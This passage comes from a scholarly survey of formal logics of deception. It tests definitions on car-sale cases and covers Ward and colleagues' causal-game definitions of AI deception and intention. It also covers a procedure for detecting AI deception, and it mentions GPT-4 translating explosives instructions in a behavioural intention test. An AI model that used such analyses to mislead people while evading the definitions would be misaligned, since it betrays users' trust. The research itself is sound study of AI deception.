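2. b believes p, and p is false, and
3. a does not believe p.

"Honesty Is the Best Policy" defines belief and intention by behaviour, to avoid ascribing a theory of mind to AI systems. An agent believes p if it acts as though it knew p is true, and would have acted differently had it known p is false. It intends to influence a variable if it would have decided differently had the effect already been achieved.

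The main example is a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9, and always defends its position to seem strong. The target attacks only signallers that retreat, so it never attacks. When the signaller is weak, it has deceived the target, which falsely believes that the signaller is strong.

With suitable payoffs, the car sale has the same structure. Nine cars in ten have a sound gearbox. The buyer gets 1 if she buys a sound car or leaves a failing one, and otherwise 0. The seller gets 2 if she buys, and 1 more if he has not hidden a fault, since he would rather be honest if it cost him nothing. She buys unless he admits a fault, and he never admits one. Neither can do better by changing policy alone, which makes this a Nash equilibrium. When the gearbox is failing, his options compare as follows:

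| What the seller does | What the buyer does | Does she believe p? | His payoff | His payoff if she were sure to buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| says it is sound | buys | yes | 2 | 2 |
| says nothing | buys | yes | 2 | 2 |
| admits the fault | leaves | no | 1 | 3 |

All three clauses hold. In the first two rows she does what she would do if she knew that the gearbox was sound, and she would have left if she had known that it was failing, so she falsely believes p. The last column shows that he would rather admit the fault if she were sure to buy, so he hides it with the intention of getting her to buy. He never acts differently when the gearbox is sound, so by the behavioural test he does not believe p.

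They hold in the same way for the lie and for the silence, because silence is one value of D_a and the calculation does not depend on which values involve speaking. The definition therefore treats commission and omission alike and needs no separate account of how an absence can be a cause.

In the earlier *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022) defined an *incentive* to deceive without using belief or intention. Roughly, a has an incentive to deceive b about G if a gains by influencing b's decision and if, could b observe G, a would have no such influence and b would act differently. Ward et al. point out that this covers lies of omission, and even cases where a keeps b from information that a does not have. A seller who refuses a test drive without ever having checked the gearbox could have such an incentive.

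The 2023 definition excludes honest mistakes. If a tennis umpire whose view is 99% accurate calls a ball in when it was out, the player acquires a false belief, but the umpire has not deceived the player because the umpire believed the call. Similarly, a submarine crew does not deceive another crew if it signals the true position of a minefield and noise garbles the message, because it did not intend the other crew's mistaken decision.

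The behavioural account of belief is less convincing for the seller. He has seen the gearbox, but because he never acts on what he saw, he counts as having no belief about it, and the account cannot distinguish lying from bullshitting. Another seller might sincerely think the gearbox is sound but be ruthless enough to keep quiet even if he knew otherwise. He does not count as believing p either, so clause 3 does not excuse him, although he made the same kind of mistake as the umpire. A buyer who wants the car for spare parts, and would buy it in any condition, also counts as having no belief about the gearbox, so nobody can give him a false one. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour may not reveal what an agent believes or intends.

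Clause 1 has a different problem, because it concerns b's decision rather than b's belief. Suppose the seller sincerely admits the car's fault and offers a discount. The buyer thinks he is joking, trusts her brother, and buys because the car is cheap. The seller intended her to buy, she believes p, p is false, and he does not believe p. Under the definition, he has deceived her, although he told her the truth and meant her to believe it.

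### Intention and the choice of alternative

The 2023 paper adds that an agent intends the best possible outcome of any variable it influences, an idea from Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) shows that this definition can give the wrong result. A video recommender gains most when a user falls asleep with the app running, though it cannot influence whether this happens. Under the older definition, the recommender intends the user to fall asleep and does not intend the viewing it does cause.

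In the new definition, an agent with policy π intentionally causes some outcomes if there is an alternative policy π′ such that

expected payoff of π ≤ expected payoff of π′ with those outcomes fixed as π would make them

and no smaller set of outcomes would do. In the sale, π is never to admit a fault and π′ is to admit every fault.

1. Under π, the seller gets 3 for each sound car and 2 for each failing one, which averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9.
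2. Under π′, he gets 3 and 1, which averages 2.8, so honesty is worse.
3. If the buyers of failing cars were sure to buy anyway, π′ would give him 3 every time, which is better than 2.9.

He therefore intentionally causes the purchases of failing cars but not of sound ones, because sound cars would be bought under either policy and holding those purchases fixed adds nothing.

The definition also allows for mixed motives. If the seller keeps quiet partly to avoid embarrassment, he might not confess even to a buyer who was sure to buy, and the simpler test would then imply that he does not intend her purchase. If the model has a variable for the embarrassment, the new definition lets one fix the purchase and the avoidance of embarrassment together, and he then counts as intending both.

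Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, the agent's decision is an actual cause of it, in Halpern's sense, in the agent's *own* model of the situation. The "but for" condition thus follows from the intention. But the agent's model may be wrong. If the seller thinks the buyer is listening to him when only her brother has convinced her, he still intends her purchase in this sense. Together with her false belief, this satisfies all three clauses of the definition of deception, even though his lie had no effect.

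When nobody can inspect an agent's model, a behavioural version of the test fixes an outcome and checks whether the agent acts differently. If it does, the outcome counts as intended. In a trial, the language model GPT-4 was asked whether to chew aspirin for a suspected heart attack. It told the user to call for help, but gave advice about aspirin once the prompt stated that an ambulance was coming, so getting help counts as an intended outcome. The same test implies that GPT-4 intended a user to learn how to make explosives, because it translated the instructions but refused when the user claimed to know already. Presumably that claim also made the request look more suspicious, so it did more than fix the outcome.

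Whether a policy counts as deceptive also depends on the alternatives considered. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) turns the definition of deception into a procedure that compares a policy with a chosen reference policy. The procedure checks every possible outcome of the chance variables and reports deception if all the clauses of the definition hold in at least one of them. If the seller's policy is to say that every gearbox is sound, it is deceptive compared with admitting every fault, but not compared with saying nothing, because the buyer would buy either way and the seller has nothing to gain from securing her decision. Choosing a reference policy raises the same question as selecting worlds for "he does not lie".

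### Adding knowledge and misinformation to the graph

In these games, belief is only a pattern in what an agent does. Barbero and colleagues offer a possible bridge back to epistemic logic by adding a knowledge operator to a causal model. Alongside the equations, their models have a set of assignments of values, which are the situations that an agent considers possible. In their example, Billie can see that a button is not pressed and a sprinkler is off, but does not know whether the circuit is closed. In fact it is closed, so the sprinkler would have worked if she had pressed the button, but she does not know that it would have. The authors prove their axioms sound and complete. One of them connects knowledge with interventions:

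[V = v]K p ≡ K[V = v]p

Here [V = v] means "if V were set to v". After an intervention, the agent knows exactly what she already knew about its effects. This causes trouble if one applies it to the buyer:

1. An intervention makes the seller admit the fault. By the axiom, she then knows that the gearbox is failing only if she already knew that it would be failing if he were made to admit it.
2. Changing his words does not change the gearbox, so this amounts to already knowing that it is failing.
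3. The admission therefore teaches her nothing.

The agent, here the buyer, knows about the intervention and so has no reason to treat the seller's words as evidence. Barbero and colleagues note that this assumption is less plausible when one reasons about *other* people's knowledge, and they consider only one agent. A logic of deception would need a buyer who takes the altered words at face value, and belief in place of knowledge.

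The more recent *Adversarial Causal Deception Scenarios* (Fritzen, Forney and colleagues, 2026) adds misinformation as a separate action. It presents a planning method for agents in contests such as the party game Mafia, where players hide their roles. An agent can investigate a variable to learn its value, intervene to change it, or misinform others about it. Misinforming leaves the true value unchanged, but anyone else who later investigates the variable sees a false one. For example, a seller who tampers with the diagnostic readout is misinforming, whereas repairing the gearbox would be an intervention.

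Agents can also make a "null choice", which means doing nothing and does not change what anyone else observes. If the buyer investigates after the seller's null choice, she sees that the gearbox is failing. If she does not, she keeps whatever expectation she had. Silence never counts as misinformation here, even when the seller could have corrected her by speaking. Fritzen and colleagues write, however, that deception often involves presenting inaction as action, as when a phishing message invents an urgent problem. A car seller would do this by claiming to have replaced a gearbox he never touched, which is deception by commission about something he left undone.

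## The definitions tested on the same hard cases

Four sales show where the definitions differ. In each, the seller believes that the gearbox is failing, and the buyer ends up believing the proposition p that the gearbox is sound.

- In the *accidental truth*, he tells her that the gearbox is sound, and she trusts him. His partner has replaced the gearbox without telling him, so what he says is true.
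- In the *brother's word*, the gearbox really is failing. The seller says that it is sound, but she ignores him because her brother has already convinced her of the same thing.
- In the *boss in earshot*, he calls the failing gearbox sound only because his boss is listening. He is sure that she knows better, but she trusts him.
- In the *double bluff*, he truthfully says that the car has just had a service, hoping that she will trust him and conclude that the gearbox is sound. She distrusts him, and reasons that he told the truth in order to be taken for a liar. So the car has had a service, she decides, and the gearbox must be sound. It is failing.

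The verdicts assume that the buyer's trust or suspicion is part of the starting situation, so the same words would always get the same reaction from her. They also assume that, except when his boss is listening, the seller is sure his words will convince her. The operator ⇒ includes the "but for" clause and compares speaking with silence, while the arrows in Meggle's formula and in Jones and Firozabadi's are material conditionals. The table covers nine definitions, including Ward, Toni and Belardinelli's definition for structural causal games. "Yes" means that the seller has deceived the buyer about the gearbox.

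| Definition | Accidental truth | Brother's word | Boss in earshot | Double bluff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firozabadi, Tan and Lee: B_a¬p ∧ E_aB_b p | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Meggle: intention, message and material conditionals | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Jones and Firozabadi: a sign and a material conditional | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| O'Neill: I_aB_b p ∧ B_a¬p ∧ B_b p | yes | yes | no | yes |
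| Sakama and Caminada, new belief by commission: (B_a¬p ∧ C_ab p) ⇒ E_aB_b p | yes | no | yes | no |
| Sakama and colleagues: LIE_ab p ⇒ B_b p, or HT_ab(q, p) ⇒ B_b p for the double bluff | yes | no | no | yes |
| Bonnet and colleagues: K_aE_aXB_b p ∧ B_aX¬p | yes | no | no | yes |
| Sakama (2021): causal rules, with p false | no | no | yes | yes |
| Ward and colleagues: intended decision, false belief | no | yes | no | yes |

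Sakama and Caminada's formula does not cover the double bluff because the seller communicates something other than p. Their formula for omission does cover it, since the buyer would also have believed an admission of the fault. Ward and colleagues' definition excludes the seller whose boss is listening, because he would have said the same thing to someone who was certain to buy and so does not intend to influence the buyer's decision. Sakama's "no" for the brother's word assumes that the modeller has written a rule naming the brother, and not the seller, as the source of the buyer's belief. Leturc and Bonnet's formula is missing from the table because its results depend on which effects the modeller lists as deliberate.

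### A belief that happens to be true

Seven of the nine definitions count the seller as a deceiver even when the buyer's belief is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out seven definitions of deceiving, from the traditional one to Chisholm and Feehan's, and none has this result, because all of them require the victim to end up mistaken or, in negative deception, ignorant. Philosophers disagree more about whether a lie must be false. Carson's definition, unlike the traditional one, requires falsity, so on his view the seller in the accidental truth case has neither lied nor deceived anyone.

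Adding ¬p to the seven formulas corrects them, and the new clause excludes nothing that it should not, as long as one applies the definition to the right sentence. In an example from Annette Barnes, Alyce puts a fake rabbit in Evelyn's garden, where a reclusive real rabbit also lives. Evelyn sees the fake one and telephones to say that she is looking at a rabbit. Her belief that there is a rabbit in the garden is true, so by the corrected definition Alyce has not deceived her about that. But her belief that she is *looking at* one is false, so the clause allows deception about it. Similarly, the seller has not deceived the buyer about the gearbox, but he has deceived her about his own opinion if she now thinks that he meant what he said.

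Barnes's example is harder to reconcile with the clause B_a¬p. Alyce cannot tell which rabbit Evelyn is looking at, so she does not believe that Evelyn's claim is false. One of Carson's definitions requires only that the deceiver not believe the claim, written ¬B_a p. Jones and Firozabadi's formula and Ward and colleagues' definition also have this weaker clause.

### What the belief rests on

Heidenreich supports the evidence condition with a case like the brother's word, in which an estate agent's customer relied on a friend. But a causal condition is enough to exclude this case, and five of the nine definitions classify it correctly without mentioning evidence.

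The evidence condition is needed to exclude cases in which someone produces a belief without giving any evidence for it. If Andrew operates on Ben's brain and Ben wakes up believing that there are vampires in England, Andrew has caused the belief and may have intended to. Leonard Linsky, Gary Fuller, Frederick Schmitt, Barnes and Mahon all deny that this is deceiving. Carson's definitions do not require evidence, so they count this case as deception.

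Jones and Firozabadi's formula suggests how to add the condition, once ⇒ replaces its material conditional:

E_aB_bE_a m ∧ (B_bE_a m ⇒ B_b p)

Under this condition, the seller gets the buyer to believe that he has done something, m, and she believes p as a result. This excludes a drug in her coffee, because she does not know about the drug, and includes the service receipt. It also wrongly excludes tricks that work by removing evidence. A seller who turns up the radio before the buyer can hear the grinding gives her nothing to reason from. The same is true of a seller who silently leaves an old belief uncorrected, so deception by omission meets the condition only when the hearer treats the silence itself as a sign.

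Fuller's version of the requirement is stricter. Andrew has not deceived Ben if he merely gets him to read an existing book that argues for vampires, but he has if he wrote the book himself. It follows that a seller who shows the buyer a genuine receipt has not deceived her, because the garage wrote it. This is hard to accept, since true documents are very useful for deceiving people. The formula above is better because it does not distinguish between making evidence and passing it on.

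### Deceiving without meaning to

Philosophers disagree about the boss in earshot. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites five works for the view that people can deceive inadvertently or by mistake, by Raphael Demos, Fuller, Chisholm and Feehan, Jonathan Adler, and Bernard Gert. Joseph Ellin, quoted in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, also allows inadvertent deception. The encyclopedia cites six works against this view, by Linsky, Winston Van Horne, Barnes, Carson, Jennifer Saul, and Paul Faulkner. Carson uses "mislead" for causing a false belief with or without the intention, and "deceive" only for doing so intentionally.

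Anyone who sides with Carson can add the clause I_aB_b p, which changes every "yes" in the boss column to "no". The clause also excludes people who are less innocent than the man with the boss. Sakama and colleagues describe a financial consultant, paid by the hour, who recommends buying stocks without knowing whether this is good advice. He wants it to sound expert but does not care whether his client believes it. If the client does believe it and loses money, the clause implies that the consultant did not deceive anyone about the stocks.

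Bonnet and colleagues' definition takes a middle position by requiring the deceiver to know that he is producing the belief, whether or not he wants to. It excludes the seller who is sure the buyer knows better, but includes the woman who tells a telephone salesman she has something on the stove, provided she knows he will believe her, even if she doesn't intend him to. This seems a better place to draw the line, because she produces a belief she knows is false and uses it to end the call.

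### The right belief by the wrong route

The traditional definition of deception requires *intentionally causing* a false belief. The formulas treat the intention and the causing as separate conditions, which loses the connection between them. If an archer's arrow bounces off a wall and into the target, he has hit what he meant to hit, but hardly intentionally. The seller in the double bluff is in a similar position, since his remark produced the belief he wanted in a way he hadn't planned.

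The formulas can express that one belief caused another, but not that one was a person's reason for the other. Suppose the seller lies, and the buyer is so annoyed at being taken for a fool that she phones her brother, who mistakenly tells her that the gearbox is sound. She would not have called without the lie, so LIE_ab p ⇒ B_b p is true. The evidence formula is also true, because she would not have called unless she believed that the seller had made the claim. But her reason for believing that the gearbox is sound is her brother's word, not the seller's.

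One way to restrict the route is to require trust. Several philosophers do this for lying. Chisholm and Feehan call a lie a breach of faith, and for Faulkner a liar intends the hearer to believe a statement because she recognises that he wants her to believe it. With q for what the seller says, a matching condition for deceiving would be:

B_bI_aB_b q ⇒ B_b p

Her belief then results from recognising that he intends her to believe q. This excludes the double bluff, because she thinks he intends her to *disbelieve* the remark about the service. It does not exclude the telephone call if what annoyed her was his wish to be believed.

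The condition also excludes clear cases of deception. In an example from Kant, someone packs a bag as though leaving on holiday, to catch a thief. The trick works only if the thief does not realise that he is meant to see the packing. A deceiver can even rely on distrust. In one joke, Pavel truthfully tells Trofim that he is going to Pinsk, and Trofim accuses him of trying to make him think of Minsk. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Pavel would have deceived Trofim if Trofim had believed that Pavel was going to Minsk, as Pavel intended. Carson objects to a trust requirement even for lying, because notorious liars could then never lie to people who they know distrust them.

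A condition that refers to the deceiver's own plan avoids these problems:

I_a(r ⇒ B_b p) ∧ (r ⇒ B_b p)

Here r is the step the deceiver is counting on, such as the thief's noticing the bag or Trofim's suspicion. In the double bluff and the telephone call, r is "she trusts the seller", which is false, so the condition excludes both. But the condition is too strict if r is very specific. A seller may expect his honest face to convince the buyer, when in fact his knowledge of gearboxes does. He has surely deceived her, even though r, described that specifically, is false. Describing r more loosely, as trust, gives the right answer, but the logic has no rule for how loosely to describe a plan. The problem is worse for half-truths than for lies, because someone who misleads with the truth takes what Adler, quoted by Sakama and colleagues, calls "a more circuitous route to his success".

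It is also doubtful whether a definition *should* exclude the double bluff. The buyer has exactly the false belief the seller wanted her to have, and she inferred it from a remark he made for that purpose. The telephone call is different because her brother gave her the reason for her belief.

### Heidenreich's yardstick

Besides its five conditions for deceiving (disbelief, a victim, intention, evidence and success), Heidenreich's 2016 review rules out any requirement of a statement. It found fault with all six accounts that it examined:

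| Account | What Heidenreich finds wrong |
|---|---|
| Firozabadi, Tan and Lee (1998) | no intention or evidence, and no success in two of the four formulas |
| Meggle (2000) | requires a statement |
| Jones and Firozabadi (2001) | no intention |
| O'Neill (2003) | no evidence |
| Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2010) | no success, and requires a statement that the speaker believes |
| Sakama and Caminada (2010) | no evidence |

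The review concludes that no definition is entirely correct. It calls those of Meggle, Jones and Firozabadi, and Sakama and Caminada the most suitable, each missing one condition. By the review's own verdicts, O'Neill's formula belongs in this group, since it too lacks only the evidence condition. But that formula can be true of a seller who has done nothing, so counting missing conditions is a poor way to judge a definition.

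The 2010 formula by Sakama, Caminada and Herzig is an early version of their definition of half-truth, and Sakama was calling it a half-truth by 2012. It is better than the 2014 version in one respect, because the hearer's rule is "if m, and I do not believe ¬p, then p" rather than "if m, then p". Mary can keep such a rule about permanent positions and stable incomes when she learns that John's company is almost bankrupt, whereas she would have to give up the simpler rule or contradict herself.

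Heidenreich's conditions are themselves open to question. Heidenreich requires intention because most authors do, but the majority is only six works to five, and the five that don't require it include the article by Chisholm and Feehan that Sakama and Caminada set out to formalise. Without that requirement, Jones and Firozabadi's definition would pass, at least if its arrow expresses a cause. If one instead dropped the evidence condition, as Carson does, O'Neill's formula and the intended versions of Sakama and Caminada's would pass. Heidenreich also does not require the belief to be false, although philosophers agree on that condition, and warns against "other restricting notions", so adding ¬p might even count as a fault.

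No list of this kind is likely to be complete. Fehige and Wessels (2019), in *Deception and the Desires That Speak against It*, expect any adequate account of deception to be "bound to be complicated". The effects they count include strengthening a false belief and weakening a true one. An all-or-nothing belief operator cannot express these changes in strength. If the buyer already leans towards thinking the gearbox is sound, and the seller's lie makes her much surer, B_b p may be true both before and after the lie.

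### Eighty-one ways to mislead

Instead of deciding which cases are deception, one can classify them all. Ismail and Attia, in *Towards a Logical Analysis of Misleading and Trust Erosion*, want agents to reason about how far to trust their sources, including sensors that have no beliefs or intentions. For them, an agent A judges an event to be misleading if:

1. in that event, a source S conveys P,
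2. S's conveying P, together with what A takes to be common ground, normally implies Q, and
3. Q is false, or S does not believe Q.

P and Q can be the same sentence. The definition requires neither intention nor success, so a student who claims to have spent the night working on a dissertation counts as misleading the professor even if the professor saw the student at a party. In the accidental truth case, the seller's statement is misleading because he does not believe it.

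Four questions then separate the varieties, each with three possible answers:

| Question | 0 | ? | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does S intend to harm A? | intends not to | neither | intends to |
| Does S intend to deceive A? | intends not to | neither | intends to |
| Does S believe P? | believes P | neither | believes ¬P |
| How would believing Q affect A? | well | neutrally | badly |

Three answers to each of four questions give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 varieties. Ismail and Attia number them from 0 to 80, and a higher number means more damage to trust. Counting the answers as 0, 1 and 2, the number is 27 × harm + 9 × deceive + 3 × belief + effect. For a seller who does not care whether he harms the buyer, this gives:

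| Sale | Harm | Deceive | Belief | Effect | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary lie about the failing gearbox | ? | 1 | 1 | 1 | 53 |
| The accidental truth | ? | 1 | 1 | 0 | 51 |
| A true remark about the service | ? | 1 | 0 | 1 | 47 |
| The boss in earshot | ? | ? | 1 | 1 | 44 |

Intention and actual falsity now affect the ranking instead of deciding whether the case counts. Harm has the greatest weight because Emma Levine and Maurice Schweitzer concluded from experiments that selfishness and willingness to harm damage trust, while deception itself does not always do so. The effect on A has the least weight because S usually cannot control it. Ismail and Attia have not yet tested the ranking on people.

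Their 81 formulas are narrower than their definition in words. In each, the clause about intending to deceive also requires S to believe that Q is false, even when S has no such intention. This excludes faulty sensors. It also excludes their mildest example, in which Steve sincerely but wrongly expects a quiz and kindly warns Ashley, who studies for it and therefore fails a different one. Another clause requires the event to cause A's belief in Q, which excludes the professor who was never fooled.

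### Agents who miss nothing

Agents are logically omniscient in the systems that define belief by arrows between worlds, a weakness that does not show up in any of the four sales. In BIC this omniscience extends to what agents communicate. Sakama and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic and leave it for future work. The weakness matters a good deal for half-truths and withholding, which depend on what a hearer fails to work out.

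Suppose the seller gives the buyer a forty-page inspection report. One page gives the rule that a gearbox is unsound if more than three readings exceed their limits, and four readings scattered through the other pages do. He hopes that the report's length will reassure her and that she will not infer that the gearbox is unsound, and this is what happens. Let q be everything that the report states.

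1. Since q logically implies ¬p, the formula q ⊃ ¬p is a logical truth. Agents in BIC communicate all logical truths, so C_ab(q ⊃ ¬p) is true.
2. He communicates q, so by axiom K he also communicates ¬p.
3. Both the half-truth HT_ab(q, p) and the withholding formula WI_ab ¬p require that he not communicate ¬p, so both are false.
4. Agents in BIC intend whatever they communicate, so he even intends to tell her that the gearbox is unsound.

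BIC cannot describe the buyer either. If she believes the report, then by axiom K she believes ¬p, and she cannot believe p as well. Hiding a fact among details is a familiar way to deceive people, but BIC does not distinguish it from stating the fact openly.

The same property makes some cases count as half-truths when nobody has told one. Suppose the seller says only that the gearbox is sound. He knows that the car has had a recent service, r, but does not mention it, and he thinks the buyer takes a recent service to show that a gearbox is sound.

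1. He communicates p, so by axiom K he communicates p ∨ r, "the gearbox is sound or the car has had a recent service".
2. He believes r, so he believes p ∨ r and communicates it sincerely.
3. He intends her to believe p, so he also intends her to believe p ∨ r.
4. He thinks that she believes r ⊃ p, which is equivalent to (p ∨ r) ⊃ p.
5. The remaining clauses of the half-truth concern p alone, and they hold for any liar who thinks that his hearer is not yet convinced.

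HT_ab(p ∨ r, p) follows, so anyone who tells a plain one-sentence lie also tells a half-truth. This does not contradict Sakama and colleagues' proof that nobody can lie and tell a half-truth with the same sentence, because the lie is p and the half-truth is p ∨ r.

Similarly, nobody in BIC can withhold just one sentence. If the seller withholds ¬p and believes that the tyres are new, he also withholds "the gearbox is unsound and the tyres are new", even if he tells her about the tyres. The same is true when ¬p is joined with anything else he believes. This makes it hard to apply Sakama and colleagues' advice to withhold as little as possible.

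Communication is easier to repair than belief. Ismail and Attia treat conveying as a basic notion, with no rule that whoever conveys P also conveys its consequences, so in their language the lie about the gearbox does not turn into a half-truth. But they still define belief by possible worlds, so the buyer who believes the inspection report would still know about the fault. Dropping axiom K for belief altogether would go too far, because she would no longer have to conclude from the service receipt and her own assumption about serviced cars that the gearbox is sound. A half-truth requires a hearer who draws the wrong conclusion and misses the right one, so the logic has to specify which inferences she makes.
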